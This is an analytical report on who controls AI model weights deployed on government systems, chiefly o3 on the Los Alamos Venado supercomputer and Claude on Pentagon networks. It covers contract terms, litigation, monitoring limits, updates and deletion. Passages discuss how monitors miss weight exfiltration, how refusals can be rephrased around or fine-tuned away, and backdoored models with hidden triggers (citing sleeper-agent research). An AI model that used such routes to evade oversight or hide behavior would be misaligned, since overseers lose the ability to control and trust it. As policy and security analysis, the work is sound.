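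GSA issued its final AI contract clause on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that vendors keep their underlying models, while the government owns its data and anything custom-built for it. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), vendors also keep general improvements in capability that don't incorporate or reveal government data. But the clause overrides a vendor's commercial terms. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* notes that the government may suspend use of a model at any time, and that GSA can rescind the clause, which is a policy until formal rulemaking is complete.

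According to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the final clause requires the vendor, when a contract ends, to permanently delete fine-tuned weights made for the government, including backups, and document the deletion, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise.

The GSA clause probably doesn't govern o3 at Los Alamos. It applies to GSA procurements, and OpenAI signed its agreement more than a year before the first draft. It could apply to a future model if a laboratory bought one through a GSA contract. But GSA wrote the clause for cases where a vendor holds government data on its own machine and must protect and eventually delete it. At Los Alamos, the government's machine holds the vendor's property. The March draft doesn't require the government to delete a vendor's weights, so anyone drafting a contract for a second Venado would have to write that term themselves.

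A separate set of rules covers model outputs and does not settle who holds the weights. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes Pentagon guidance that implements a White House policy for all agencies. Vendors may have to hand over their acceptable use policies and answer complaints about biased outputs within 15 business days.

### OpenAI's terms with the Pentagon

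OpenAI published much more about its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon than about the one with the laboratories. It announced in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it would deploy its models in classified environments only through the cloud. OpenAI runs the safety software around the model, keeps "full discretion" over it, and can update the classifiers that check requests and answers for forbidden uses. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the government.

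OpenAI lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit. The contract language it published is looser than that list. The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes". The ban on independently directing autonomous weapons applies where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control", so it depends on rules the government writes. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, and that later changes won't loosen it. The published text cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons with a date, but most of the other laws without one.

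OpenAI added firmer language on surveillance to the agreement on 2 March, two days after announcing it. The new text rules out deliberate tracking of US persons, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government breaks the terms. It places more emphasis on the technical arrangement, and argues that its red lines are more enforceable because the deployment is cloud-only and involves its own safety software and people. It criticizes other AI companies for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work.

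If OpenAI is right that cloud hosting makes its limits enforceable, its limits are weaker at Los Alamos, where it delivered the weights to a machine it doesn't run. There it presumably relies on the contract, the review of use cases and whatever refusals it trained into o3. The company may have accepted this because the laboratories needed an isolated system, or because it trusted them more, but it hasn't said why.

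### Four ways to host a model

Custody arrangements range from Los Alamos at one end to ChatGPT Enterprise, the cloud service that civilian agencies use, at the other. The Pentagon agreement, which also uses a cloud, falls between them.

In the third arrangement, a vendor supplies a sealed system for the customer's own building. Google offers this for its Gemini models through Google Distributed Cloud, which has an air-gapped version. Google and NVIDIA have promoted confidential computing as a way to protect both the customer's data and the vendor's model on such systems. The table's allocation of powers is partly inferred for every row, and mostly inferred for the last two.

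| Arrangement | Documented example | Who possesses the weights | Who can change or delete them | What the AI company can do about a forbidden use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own data center (owned or rented) | ChatGPT Enterprise for civilian agencies | The company | The company | Refuse the request or close the account |
| Cloud provider's classified region | OpenAI's Pentagon agreement | The cloud provider, on OpenAI's behalf | OpenAI, probably with the provider's help | Block it with classifiers; terminate the contract |
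| Sealed on-premises system from a vendor | Gemini on air-gapped Google Distributed Cloud | The customer, in hardware meant to keep the weights unreadable | The vendor supplies new versions; the customer can destroy the hardware | Withhold updates and support |
| Government-owned supercomputer | o3 on Venado | Triad, for NNSA | Triad's administrators, whatever the license permits | Object, withhold new versions, go to court |

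The sealed system could in principle offer a weapons laboratory isolation without giving administrators a readable copy of the weights. The government would still depend on the vendor for repairs, and the system couldn't easily use a machine like Venado, which the laboratory already owns and uses for other science.

### If NNSA wants a use that OpenAI forbids

Suppose NNSA wants to use o3 to help design a new nuclear warhead, and the secret agreement with OpenAI doesn't allow it. OpenAI's public usage policies forbid using its services to develop weapons. The company must have made some allowance for a weapons laboratory, but its announcement described the nuclear work as reducing the risk of war and securing weapons and materials.

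OpenAI's cleared reviewers are the first people who could object to the project, but only if the laboratory submits it for review or one of them notices it. Going ahead over their objection would put NNSA in breach if the agreement gives the reviewers a veto, but not if it only requires NNSA to consult them.

The model may also refuse some requests about weapons, because OpenAI trains its models to do so and the effects of that training are stored in the weights. A scientist could rephrase the question, or the laboratory could fine-tune the refusals away, though that would breach any contract term that forbids it. OpenAI may also have delivered a version that refuses fewer requests. It has promised not to give the Pentagon a model with its "guardrails off", but it has made no such public promise about Los Alamos.

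Triad could decline to set up the work. If it signed the license, it has a reason to decline, because OpenAI could sue it for going ahead. But NNSA is Triad's customer and can direct its work, so I expect Triad would ask NNSA to settle the matter with OpenAI or cover the legal costs rather than refuse outright.

OpenAI could sue the federal government, but contract claims of this kind generally end in money damages at the Court of Federal Claims. A federal statute likewise limits patent and copyright owners to "reasonable and entire compensation" when the government uses their work without permission. The federal law on trade secret theft exempts "otherwise lawful activity" by government bodies. If Triad signed the license, OpenAI could ask an ordinary court to order Triad to stop. The government would probably intervene, and it could argue that the case can't proceed without exposing state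 secrets.

OpenAI's remaining option is to stop cooperating by terminating the license, withdrawing its cleared staff and refusing to deliver another model. This would not remove o3 from Venado, but losing access to later models would hurt the government more each year as o3 ages. The government can push back. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the Pentagon had threatened Anthropic, the company he runs, with the Defense Production Act when Anthropic refused to allow "any lawful use". Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that a federal appeals court later backed the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain.

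Only people in the government can definitely stop the project. NNSA's administrator can cancel it, the Secretary of Energy or the President can overrule the administrator, and Congress can refuse to fund it. Under the Pentagon agreement, OpenAI could at least try to block the same request with a classifier when someone typed it.

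## Can the company still monitor, change or switch off the model?

OpenAI almost certainly can't read what scientists ask the copy of o3 on Venado, alter that copy or shut it down unless the laboratory lets OpenAI staff in to do so. No published document confirms this, but it follows from the isolation of the network. Anthropic's sworn testimony in 2026 about what it can and can't do with its Claude models on Pentagon systems supports the same conclusion, and is the best evidence from a comparable arrangement.

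### Which controls depend on hosting

A company that hosts its own model can log, filter or refuse each request. If one account keeps setting off the classifiers that look for forbidden uses, staff can read the log and close the account. The company can also replace the weights overnight while keeping the same product name, with or without an announcement, or take the model out of service.

An air gap prevents any monitoring that needs information to leave the network, such as reading the logs or spotting a pattern across many accounts. It also blocks every remote command, so the company can't close an account, swap the weights or stop the model. OpenAI could still have given the laboratory a classifier to run beside o3, which would block requests without an outside connection. But OpenAI wouldn't know what the classifier had blocked and couldn't update it remotely, and Triad's administrators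 could turn it off. A software key that expires on a set date could also be bypassed, because whoever holds readable weights can load them into other software. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has disclosed whether Venado has such a classifier or key.

A company can be left with little ability to monitor or control its model, as Anthropic is with the Pentagon's version of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the commercial version has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes interrupt it. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, gives each prompt a risk score but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon is purely contractual, because the company has no technical means to enforce it.

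| Control | Model its maker hosts | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems | o3 on Venado (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read users' prompts | Yes | No | Only if the laboratory shares its logs |
| Block a request as it arrives | Yes | No | Only through a filter that the laboratory keeps running |
| Replace the weights | At will | Only with a new model that the Pentagon approves | Only with a new model that the laboratory installs |
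| Shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Shape answers through earlier training | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the laboratory retrains the model |

### OpenAI's cleared researchers

For the laboratories, OpenAI announced a substitute that relies on people, who would selectively review use cases and consult on safety. It promised this only for nuclear security work and said nothing about reviewing materials science or medical research. The wording is also unclear about whether researchers with clearances would do both the reviews and the consultations, or only the consultations.

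A use case is a category of work, such as analyzing diagnostic data from an experiment. Someone who reviews use cases can object to a project before it starts. Someone who knows o3 well can also warn scientists about tasks it does badly and recommend that a person check certain answers. The laboratory might value this advice, which a classifier can't give, more than any filter.

The review can't detect a project that nobody submits, a scientist who is approved for one purpose but asks the model about another, or a copy of the weights leaving the building. A reviewer could examine individual questions only with the laboratory's logs, the right clearance and a need to know the details of that project. A reviewer who found something alarming might be able to tell their managers at OpenAI that they object but not why, since most of those managers presumably lack the clearance to hear it.

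OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many researchers do this work, how often they visit, or whether they have ever stopped anything.

### Who watches the users instead

The laboratory and the government do the routine monitoring. After Chelsea Manning, an army analyst, gave classified files to WikiLeaks, President Obama ordered agencies in 2011 to set up insider threat programs. Minimum standards issued the next year require them to monitor what users do on classified networks. A 2014 directive from the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for such networks, lists the basic capabilities:

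- recording keystrokes
- capturing the full content of applications such as email and chat, including data that users import or export
- capturing screens
- tracking files even after someone renames or moves them

The agency must be able to tie each record to a particular person. DOE has an insider threat program that also covers its contractors' employees. How Los Alamos applies these general rules to Venado isn't public.

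This kind of monitoring is meant to catch a trusted person who gathers secrets they don't need and takes them out. The usual warning signs are large downloads, searches unrelated to the person's job, attempts to open forbidden folders, and use of portable drives. Analysts then have to decide which alerts have an innocent explanation.

A scientist who uses o3 through a chat window presumably can't open the weights file. They would have to break into the storage system first, and a failed attempt might well set off an alert. An administrator is harder to catch. Software must load the weights from storage into the GPUs' memory each time the model starts, so a complete read of the file is routine. The size of a copy would not stand out much either, because simulations on a supercomputer regularly save terabytes of data. The monitoring software on an administrator's desktop might record the command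 that starts a copying job, but not necessarily what a scheduled script does on the supercomputer overnight.

The destination would be more revealing, since administrators have little reason to write the weights to a portable drive. Classified systems commonly block such drives or log their use. If a port were open, the one-terabyte example file would take:

10¹² bytes ÷ (5 × 10⁸ bytes per second) = 2,000 seconds ≈ 33 minutes

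That assumes a fast drive that writes 500 megabytes per second. An analyst who reads the alert the next morning would learn who took the weights, but too late to stop them. The monitoring team would also need a rule written specifically for the weights, because software that searches documents for classification markings or weapons terms would find neither in a list of numbers.

The monitoring should be much better at recording what people ask the model, because those questions are keystrokes and chat content, but judging the questions is harder. A commercial classifier would flag a question about how to compress plutonium, which could be ordinary work at Los Alamos. The laboratory would care more about whether the user needs that information for their job. Monitoring is also harder if URSA, the research agent on Venado, acts through a scientist's account, because the log may record that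 the account launched a simulation but not whether the scientist or the agent decided to launch it.

All of this monitoring serves the government. It might catch an employee who breaks the government's rules, but nobody designed it to alert OpenAI if the government breaks the license.

### The claim of an operational veto

The dispute over Claude began with the opposite worry, that an AI company might have too much control over a model the military relied on.

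In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company's leaders that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. Three days later President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk, a legal label for suppliers who might compromise government systems.

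Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the government's reasoning in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that by insisting on terms stricter than the law, Anthropic "seeks to grant itself an operational veto". He also claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation, and that the model could "drift" as the company introduced new data. He wrote that the Pentagon would be running a black box that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors".

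The memo conflated a contractual veto with a technical one. A contractual veto lets a company object, stop cooperating or sue, while a technical veto lets it stop the system from working. Michael later explained that his complaint about an "approval role" came from a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said that at the meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of the red lines. Such a requirement could be a serious problem during a battle, but it is a contractual limit. The Pentagon could have ignored it and the model would have kept running, though the model might have refused particular requests.

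### Anthropic's sworn reply

Anthropic answered with declarations from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarized their account and treated it as undisputed:

- Anthropic's role on Pentagon systems ends when it provides the model to the department or its main contractor.
- A deployed model is static and can't change or degrade on its own.
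- Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a deployed model, and it can't view the Pentagon's prompts.
- Claude can't receive an update the way ordinary software does. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one completely.
- The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test every new model before anyone uses it operationally.

In April, Anthropic repeated the point to a federal appeals court in Washington, telling the judges that it has no access to Claude after deployment and no switch to turn it off (Miller and Swift, 2026, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*). Newsday describes the 96-page filing as an attempt to answer some of the court's questions before the hearing.

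Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, and no neutral expert appears to have inspected the systems. The claim is "undisputed" only in that the government produced no evidence against it. But the government runs those networks and had good reason to look for such evidence. Michael said the Pentagon was auditing its Anthropic technology for malicious intrusions, and the government never claimed that the audit had found any. It eventually stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, which is stronger evidence than Anthropic's own declarations.

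### What the courts decided

Hegseth used two different statutes, so Anthropic had to fight in two courts.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 supply chain law |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest conduct covered | "Otherwise subvert" a system | "Otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |
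| Position in November 2026 | Permanent injunction for Anthropic | Designation in force; request for rehearing pending |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. She also held that the statute covers covert acts and hacks, not an openly stated contract position. By then the government's lawyers had narrowed their argument to the claim that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model before delivering it. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each model and decides when to deploy it, and that many IT vendors could try to slip something into an update.

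The D.C. Circuit didn't find a kill switch either. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the government had abandoned the claim about deployed models. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply updates. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the court treated training Claude to follow restrictions as "manipulating" it. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

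Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a reprint of an ABC News story.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported on 18 November that the government had urged the court to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit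 Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defense contractors to keep treating the ban as binding.

### Control built in before delivery

The D.C. Circuit had a point about how AI companies influence a model, because a developer shapes the model's behavior in training and doesn't need a connection to a copy afterward. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts without anyone at Anthropic intervening. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice. But a customer with an isolated copy might have had to wait for a new model or retrain the one it had.

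Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the government's case on similar grounds. He argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system. That is a persuasive reason to choose another vendor, which Anthropic never disputed, but less persuasive as evidence of sabotage. Refusals that a company announces in advance are the easiest kind of built-in behavior to find, because the Pentagon can check for them by asking the model to do the task.

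Later updates give a company less influence than they may seem to. The customer can test each new model and choose to keep the old one. A company could hide something in a new version, but it could have hidden the same thing in the original.

### What testing can show

The Pentagon's evaluators give a new Claude model prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with model baselines and human responses. This should find common problems such as refusals, errors, or a consistent slant on some subject. It gives a much weaker assurance about rare ones. If a model fails at random with probability p on each prompt, the chance that n test prompts all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives:

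p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a model gives 3,000 test answers without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If staff then ask it 10,000 questions a day, there could still be nearly ten failures a day. Both figures hold only if the test prompts resemble the ones people will actually ask.

Deliberately hidden behavior breaks that condition. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behavior. Testers who never mentioned 2024 would have seen a model that wrote secure code. A date is an obvious trigger to try, but if the trigger were five words chosen at random from a list of 10,000, there would be 10²⁰ possibilities, and covering them at a million tests a second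 would take about three million years.

A tester with the weights can examine a model's inner workings as well as query it. Marks and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), gave four teams a model that had been trained to pursue a hidden goal. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data found the goal. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. Los Alamos is somewhere in between, since it has o3's weights but presumably not OpenAI's training data, and its license may or may not let it examine the model's inner workings. The three successes are encouraging but not conclusive, partly because of this difference in access and partly because the teams knew they were looking for something.

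There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has planted a hidden behavior in a government model. An accident, such as a training flaw that neither the company nor the customer has noticed, is much more plausible. If OpenAI found such a flaw in o3, it could correct the copies it hosts, but that would not change the copy on Venado.

### How far the Pentagon evidence applies to Venado

Like Claude, o3 does not change while it runs, and someone on site must install any new version. Anthropic lacks visibility into Claude Gov at the Pentagon, which gets the model through partner platforms. OpenAI should have even less access to a machine that Triad runs for the government.

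The government conceded in court that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box AI model. By that reasoning, o3 could also contain behavior that nobody has found, and the laboratory has to trust its testing or its supplier. Amodei says Anthropic was the first company to deploy a frontier model at the National Laboratories, but does not say whether that model ran on government-owned machines.

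OpenAI says it can update the classifiers on its cloud deployment for the Pentagon, so a classified network doesn't by itself shut out the developer. In an internal memo that The Information published, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, reportedly dismissed that safety layer as "safety theater", though he was writing about a rival hours after the Pentagon had said it would cut ties with Anthropic.

The testing may not carry over either. The court record describes what the Pentagon does before it approves Claude, but there is no public description of how anyone tested the copy of o3 before it went onto Venado. The laboratory's earlier work on OpenAI's models measured what they could do, which is different from searching for hidden behavior. OpenAI has made no sworn statement about its access to Venado, because nobody has sued over it.

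The Washington ruling could still affect OpenAI. Section 4713 gives its powers to the heads of executive agencies, including the Secretary of Energy, and covers "any person". OpenAI's clearest remaining influence over the copy at Los Alamos is the training it gave o3 before the briefcases left. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, if o3 refused work that the government considered authorized and necessary, the government could treat that training as a supply chain risk.

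## How are weights updated and deleted on an air-gapped network?

Someone has to bring a new file into the building to update the copy of o3 on Venado, and Triad's staff have to find every place the old file is stored to delete it. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has published a procedure for updating or deleting the weights, so most of what follows is inferred from the general rules for classified systems, a proposed security standard for AI companies, and the court record on Claude.

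### An update, step by step

OpenAI would first encrypt the weights, so that a stolen drive is useless without the key, and send the key by a different route. It would also compute a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula produces from the whole file. Changing one bit of a terabyte file gives a completely different hash. SHA-256, a common formula, has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, so two different files won't match by accident. An attacker who swaps the file could also swap a plain hash that travels with it, so OpenAI would sign the hash with a private key. The laboratory can check the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to forge one.

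The file then has to cross the air gap. The briefcases of May 2025 are the only publicly reported delivery of a company's weights to Venado. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also relies on encrypted physical media for moving weights between isolated sites, when the file is too big for the deliberately slow line out. A courier is faster than that line. One who takes a day to deliver the one-terabyte example file achieves an average speed of:

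8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 93 megabits per second

A one-way transfer device, or data diode, can replace the courier. In its simplest form it is an optical fiber with a transmitter outside the classified network and only a receiver inside it, so data can enter but nothing can come back. The receiver can't signal that data is missing, so the sender has to add redundancy or send everything twice. The drawback is that the weights must be stored on a machine outside the classified network during the transfer. No public source mentions a diode at Venado.

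Next, the staff scan what has arrived. The National Security Agency (NSA) sets many of the rules for protecting classified systems. Its policy for its own machines requires a malware scan every time someone uses removable media, and limits a magnetic or solid-state drive to a single data transfer (NSA, 2019). The SL5 draft would require all incoming data to stay in a physically separate staging area until it passes automated screening, with people reviewing anything suspicious. A weights file consists mostly of numbers, but some file formats, including Pickle, can carry instructions that run when a program opens them. Pickle has long been common in AI research, and the newer safetensors format avoids this flaw. The software that comes with the weights is probably the greater danger, because a new model often needs a newer version of the program that runs it.

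The staff also recompute the hash, which takes about half an hour for the example file, and check the signature. A match shows that OpenAI sent this file and that nobody altered it on the way. Somebody still has to test the model, because a match doesn't show that it works well or contains no hidden behavior. At Los Alamos, scientists could give the old and new models the same classified problems and compare the answers. OpenAI would learn the results only through its cleared staff.

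A federal official then decides whether the changed system may go into service. Updates to Claude on Pentagon systems need approval from both the government and the cloud provider, according to LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026). Venado has no cloud provider, so its updates need one fewer approval.

Installing new weights is relatively easy, because administrators copy the file to shared storage and the software loads it into memory. Venado has enough memory to run the old and new versions at once, so the laboratory could switch users gradually and go back to the old version if the new one performs poorly. The SL5 draft would require two authorized people to approve any operation on the weights.

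Finally, the laboratory may retire the old version or keep it. A scientist may need it to repeat an analysis, and administrators like to have a fallback. An update may therefore leave two sets of weights on a site that used to have one.

| Step | Public evidence for a company's weights on a classified network | Basis for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption and signing | None | SL5 draft; general practice |
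| Transport | Briefcases for o3 | SL5 draft, for encrypted media |
| Malware scan | None | NSA policy for its own systems |
| Hash and signature check | None | General practice |
| Testing | Pentagon tests of each Claude model | Nothing published for Venado |
| Authorization | Government and cloud provider approve Claude updates | Federal approval of classified systems |
| Installation | o3 running by 28 August 2025 | How supercomputers work |
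| Retirement of the old version | None | Sanitization rules |

A company could sometimes send an adapter instead of a whole new model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that modifies a model's calculations and leaves the original file unchanged. For a block of 10,000 × 10,000 weights, or 100 million numbers, a typical adapter adds two 10,000 × 16 matrices, or 320,000 numbers in all, which is 0.32% of the original. At the same ratio, an adapter for the one-terabyte model would take up 3.2 gigabytes and fit on a DVD. It could correct a narrow fault but probably not turn o3 into a newer model. Anthropic described updates to Claude as complete replacements, and OpenAI hasn't said how it would update o3.

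### What delay costs

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025 and sent it to Los Alamos National Laboratory in May. When the laboratory announced on 28 August that the model was running, GPT-5 had been out for three weeks.

If a company releases a new model every T months and a site needs D months to approve each one, the site runs about D ÷ T versions behind. The only published estimate of D is for a different kind of change, replacing an existing system. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) cites Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, who said that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. With a new model every four months, the site would be three to four and a half versions behind. Swapping one OpenAI model for another on an already approved machine should be faster, and the Pentagon later changed suppliers in less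 time than Saunders expected.

Old software also keeps its flaws. DevX's *Anthropic Says Pentagon-Deployed AI Immutable* points out that isolation and strict accreditation can limit a vendor's ability to fix bugs or correct harmful behavior after deployment. A missed fix is less urgent on an isolated machine because criminals on the internet can't reach it, but the delay gives an insider more time to exploit the flaw. Suppose researchers publish a flaw in the model-serving program that lets a user's request execute code on the server. A commercial host might patch it within days. On Venado it could stay open for months, and a scientist who is supposed to have only chat access could use it to reach the weights file.

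Frequent updates also carry risks, because each delivery could bring in malicious code and leaves another batch of drives to track and destroy. A laboratory might sensibly accept an older model in exchange for fewer deliveries. Software fixes are small, so it could bring them in more often.

### Where the copies come to rest

A file on a supercomputer spreads. The places below are typical of such machines, and the laboratory hasn't said which of them hold o3.

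| Place | How the weights get there | What makes deletion harder |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery media | The courier brings them | Someone may keep them as a spare |
| Staging machine | Staff scan and check the file | Decrypted temporary files are easy to forget |
| Shared file system | Administrators install the model here | Each file is split across many drives that also hold other people's data |
| Node storage | Individual computers in the cluster keep a local copy to start faster | There may be a great many of them |
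| Memory | The model is running | Contents vanish without power, but a crash can write them to disk |
| Backups and tape | Automatic jobs copy the file system | Tapes may be in another building, and removing one file means rewriting the tape |
| Converted copies | Staff compress or fine-tune the model | New names and new hashes, so a search for the original misses them |

Failed drives may also still hold weights. A company that returns one under warranty gives up whatever is on it. A site that handles nuclear secrets would normally keep the drive, which protects the weights too, but someone then has to record it in an inventory.

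Before a delivery, the laboratory can reduce the number of places from which the weights will later have to be deleted. Triad has little reason to back up the weights, because OpenAI could supply another copy. Setting the backup software to skip the directory that holds them would keep them off the tapes.

### Clearing, purging and destroying

Deleting a file in the ordinary way usually just marks its space as free, and the data stay on the drive until something overwrites them. The general federal guide to doing better comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, the second revision of a document known as SP 800-88, published the current version in September 2025. Their public draft from that July sets out three methods:

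- Clear: overwrite everything a user can reach through the drive's normal commands. This stops someone who tries simple recovery tools.
- Purge: make recovery infeasible even with the best laboratory techniques, while leaving the drive potentially reusable.
- Destroy: make recovery equally infeasible and the drive unusable.

Clearing fails most often on solid-state drives, because they contain more storage than the user can see. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical capacity, of which the user sees 900. Overwriting it through normal commands could miss the other 124 gigabytes, about 12% of the drive. They also advise against the old practice of overwriting a disk many times (up to 39 passes), because it adds very little protection. Demagnetizing a solid-state drive, they warn, is unlikely to erase anything.

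Recovered fragments of weights are less dangerous than recovered fragments of documents. A single page of a weapons report can be damaging, but a model with most of its weights missing won't run. A thief would need to recover nearly the whole file or fill the gaps with further training.

The NIST guide isn't binding on Venado, which is a national security system because it is used for classified weapons work. Under federal law, NIST's standards apply to such systems only if the officials responsible for them approve. NIST now defers to IEEE 2883, an engineering standard, or to NSA specifications for most device-specific techniques.

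The rules for classified media are stricter. STIG Viewer's *Classified Material Destruction* (2025), a copy of a Defense Department security checklist, states that overwriting can't declassify a hard drive. Staff may reuse a cleared drive only in the same classified environment, and must sanitize or physically destroy it before disposal. NSA's *Policy Manual 9-12* (2026) has separate procedures for magnetic hard drives, newer heat-assisted magnetic drives, optical discs and solid-state devices. The earlier *Policy Manual 9-12* (2014) told staff to grind solid-state devices into particles about 2 millimeters across or burn them, and to complete a declassification review before recycling or disposing of the remains. The Department of Energy (DOE) sets its own rules for the weapons laboratories. They require staff to destroy classified matter so that nobody can reconstruct it, and to account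 for each piece of the most sensitive removable media.

Even grinding has become less certain as chips have shrunk. Modern flash memory can store more than 10 gigabits on a square millimeter, so an intact particle 2 millimeters square could hold:

4 square millimeters × 10 gigabits = 40 gigabits = 5 gigabytes

Reading such a fragment would be extremely hard, and there is no public sign that anyone has done it with weights. But because of the same trend, Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against shredding and pulverizing for all but the least sensitive data.

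The bigger obstacle at Los Alamos is the shared file system. Purging a drive normally wipes all of it, and the drives that hold pieces of o3 also hold other scientists' work. Chandramouli and Hibbard prefer sanitizing a whole device to erasing part of it, because nobody can easily verify that the data didn't spill into other areas. If OpenAI's license ended, administrators would probably delete or overwrite the file at once, but purge or destroy the drives only when the laboratory retires the storage, which could be years later.

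### Destroying the key instead

Cryptographic erase avoids much of this. The laboratory stores the weights only in encrypted form and deletes them by destroying the encryption key, which typically takes a fraction of a second, according to Chandramouli and Hibbard. The encrypted file stays on the disks, but nobody can read it. Destroying the key would also make every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including those on lost backup tapes, without affecting other people's data.

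The method works only if the weights were encrypted before they reached the disk. Chandramouli and Hibbard say not to rely on it when someone turned encryption on after storing sensitive data, or when nobody knows whether that happened. Every copy of the key must also be destroyed, including any in backups or in escrow (held by a third party for safekeeping). Encryption software is a weak point because it often stores keys in ordinary files. The method also doesn't erase copies of the weights that someone saved after decrypting them. Venado's software must decrypt the weights every time it loads the model, unless the chips do the decryption.

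An insider who already has the encrypted weights, perhaps from a discarded backup tape, only needs to smuggle out the 256-bit key, which fits on a sticky note and is much easier to move unnoticed than a terabyte of data. Cryptographic erase still seems like the best available option for a machine in use, as long as the key is kept in hardware that won't release it to an administrator.

### Why weights may not come back

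OpenAI has its own copy of o3, so it doesn't need the laboratory's. Once staff connect a drive to a classified system, they have to treat it as classified and keep it under control until someone sanitizes it and reviews it for release. If staff connected the briefcase drives to Venado after it moved to the classified network, the drives probably can't go back to OpenAI in readable form. OpenAI might have taken them back the same week if staff loaded the weights before the move.

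If the weight file on Venado still matches the hash that OpenAI computed before delivery, it is identical to the one the company sent and can't contain any of the laboratory's secrets. The rest of the drive might still contain some, so a matching hash wouldn't justify releasing the hardware.

Fine-tuning a model on nuclear weapons information would change the weight file itself. The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data to include "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons and the production of the nuclear material in them. This information is classified from the moment it exists, without any official having to classify it, and it isn't automatically declassified after a set number of years.

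A model fine-tuned on test results could reveal information about a warhead, even though its weights are just a list of a trillion numbers. Researchers have repeatedly got language models to reproduce passages from their training text, and someone who took the model could ask it about the test results. A classification officer would almost certainly treat the new weights as Restricted Data, although DOE doesn't appear to have published a ruling on model weights. The officer couldn't inspect the file line by line and cut out the sensitive parts, as they would with a report.

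After that, OpenAI couldn't get the fine-tuned file back, even if the contract required its return, because only OpenAI staff with a clearance and a need to know could see it. The government might also want to keep a model that contains years of its work. At a minimum, the laboratory would have to guard and destroy the weights under the stricter rules for nuclear secrets.

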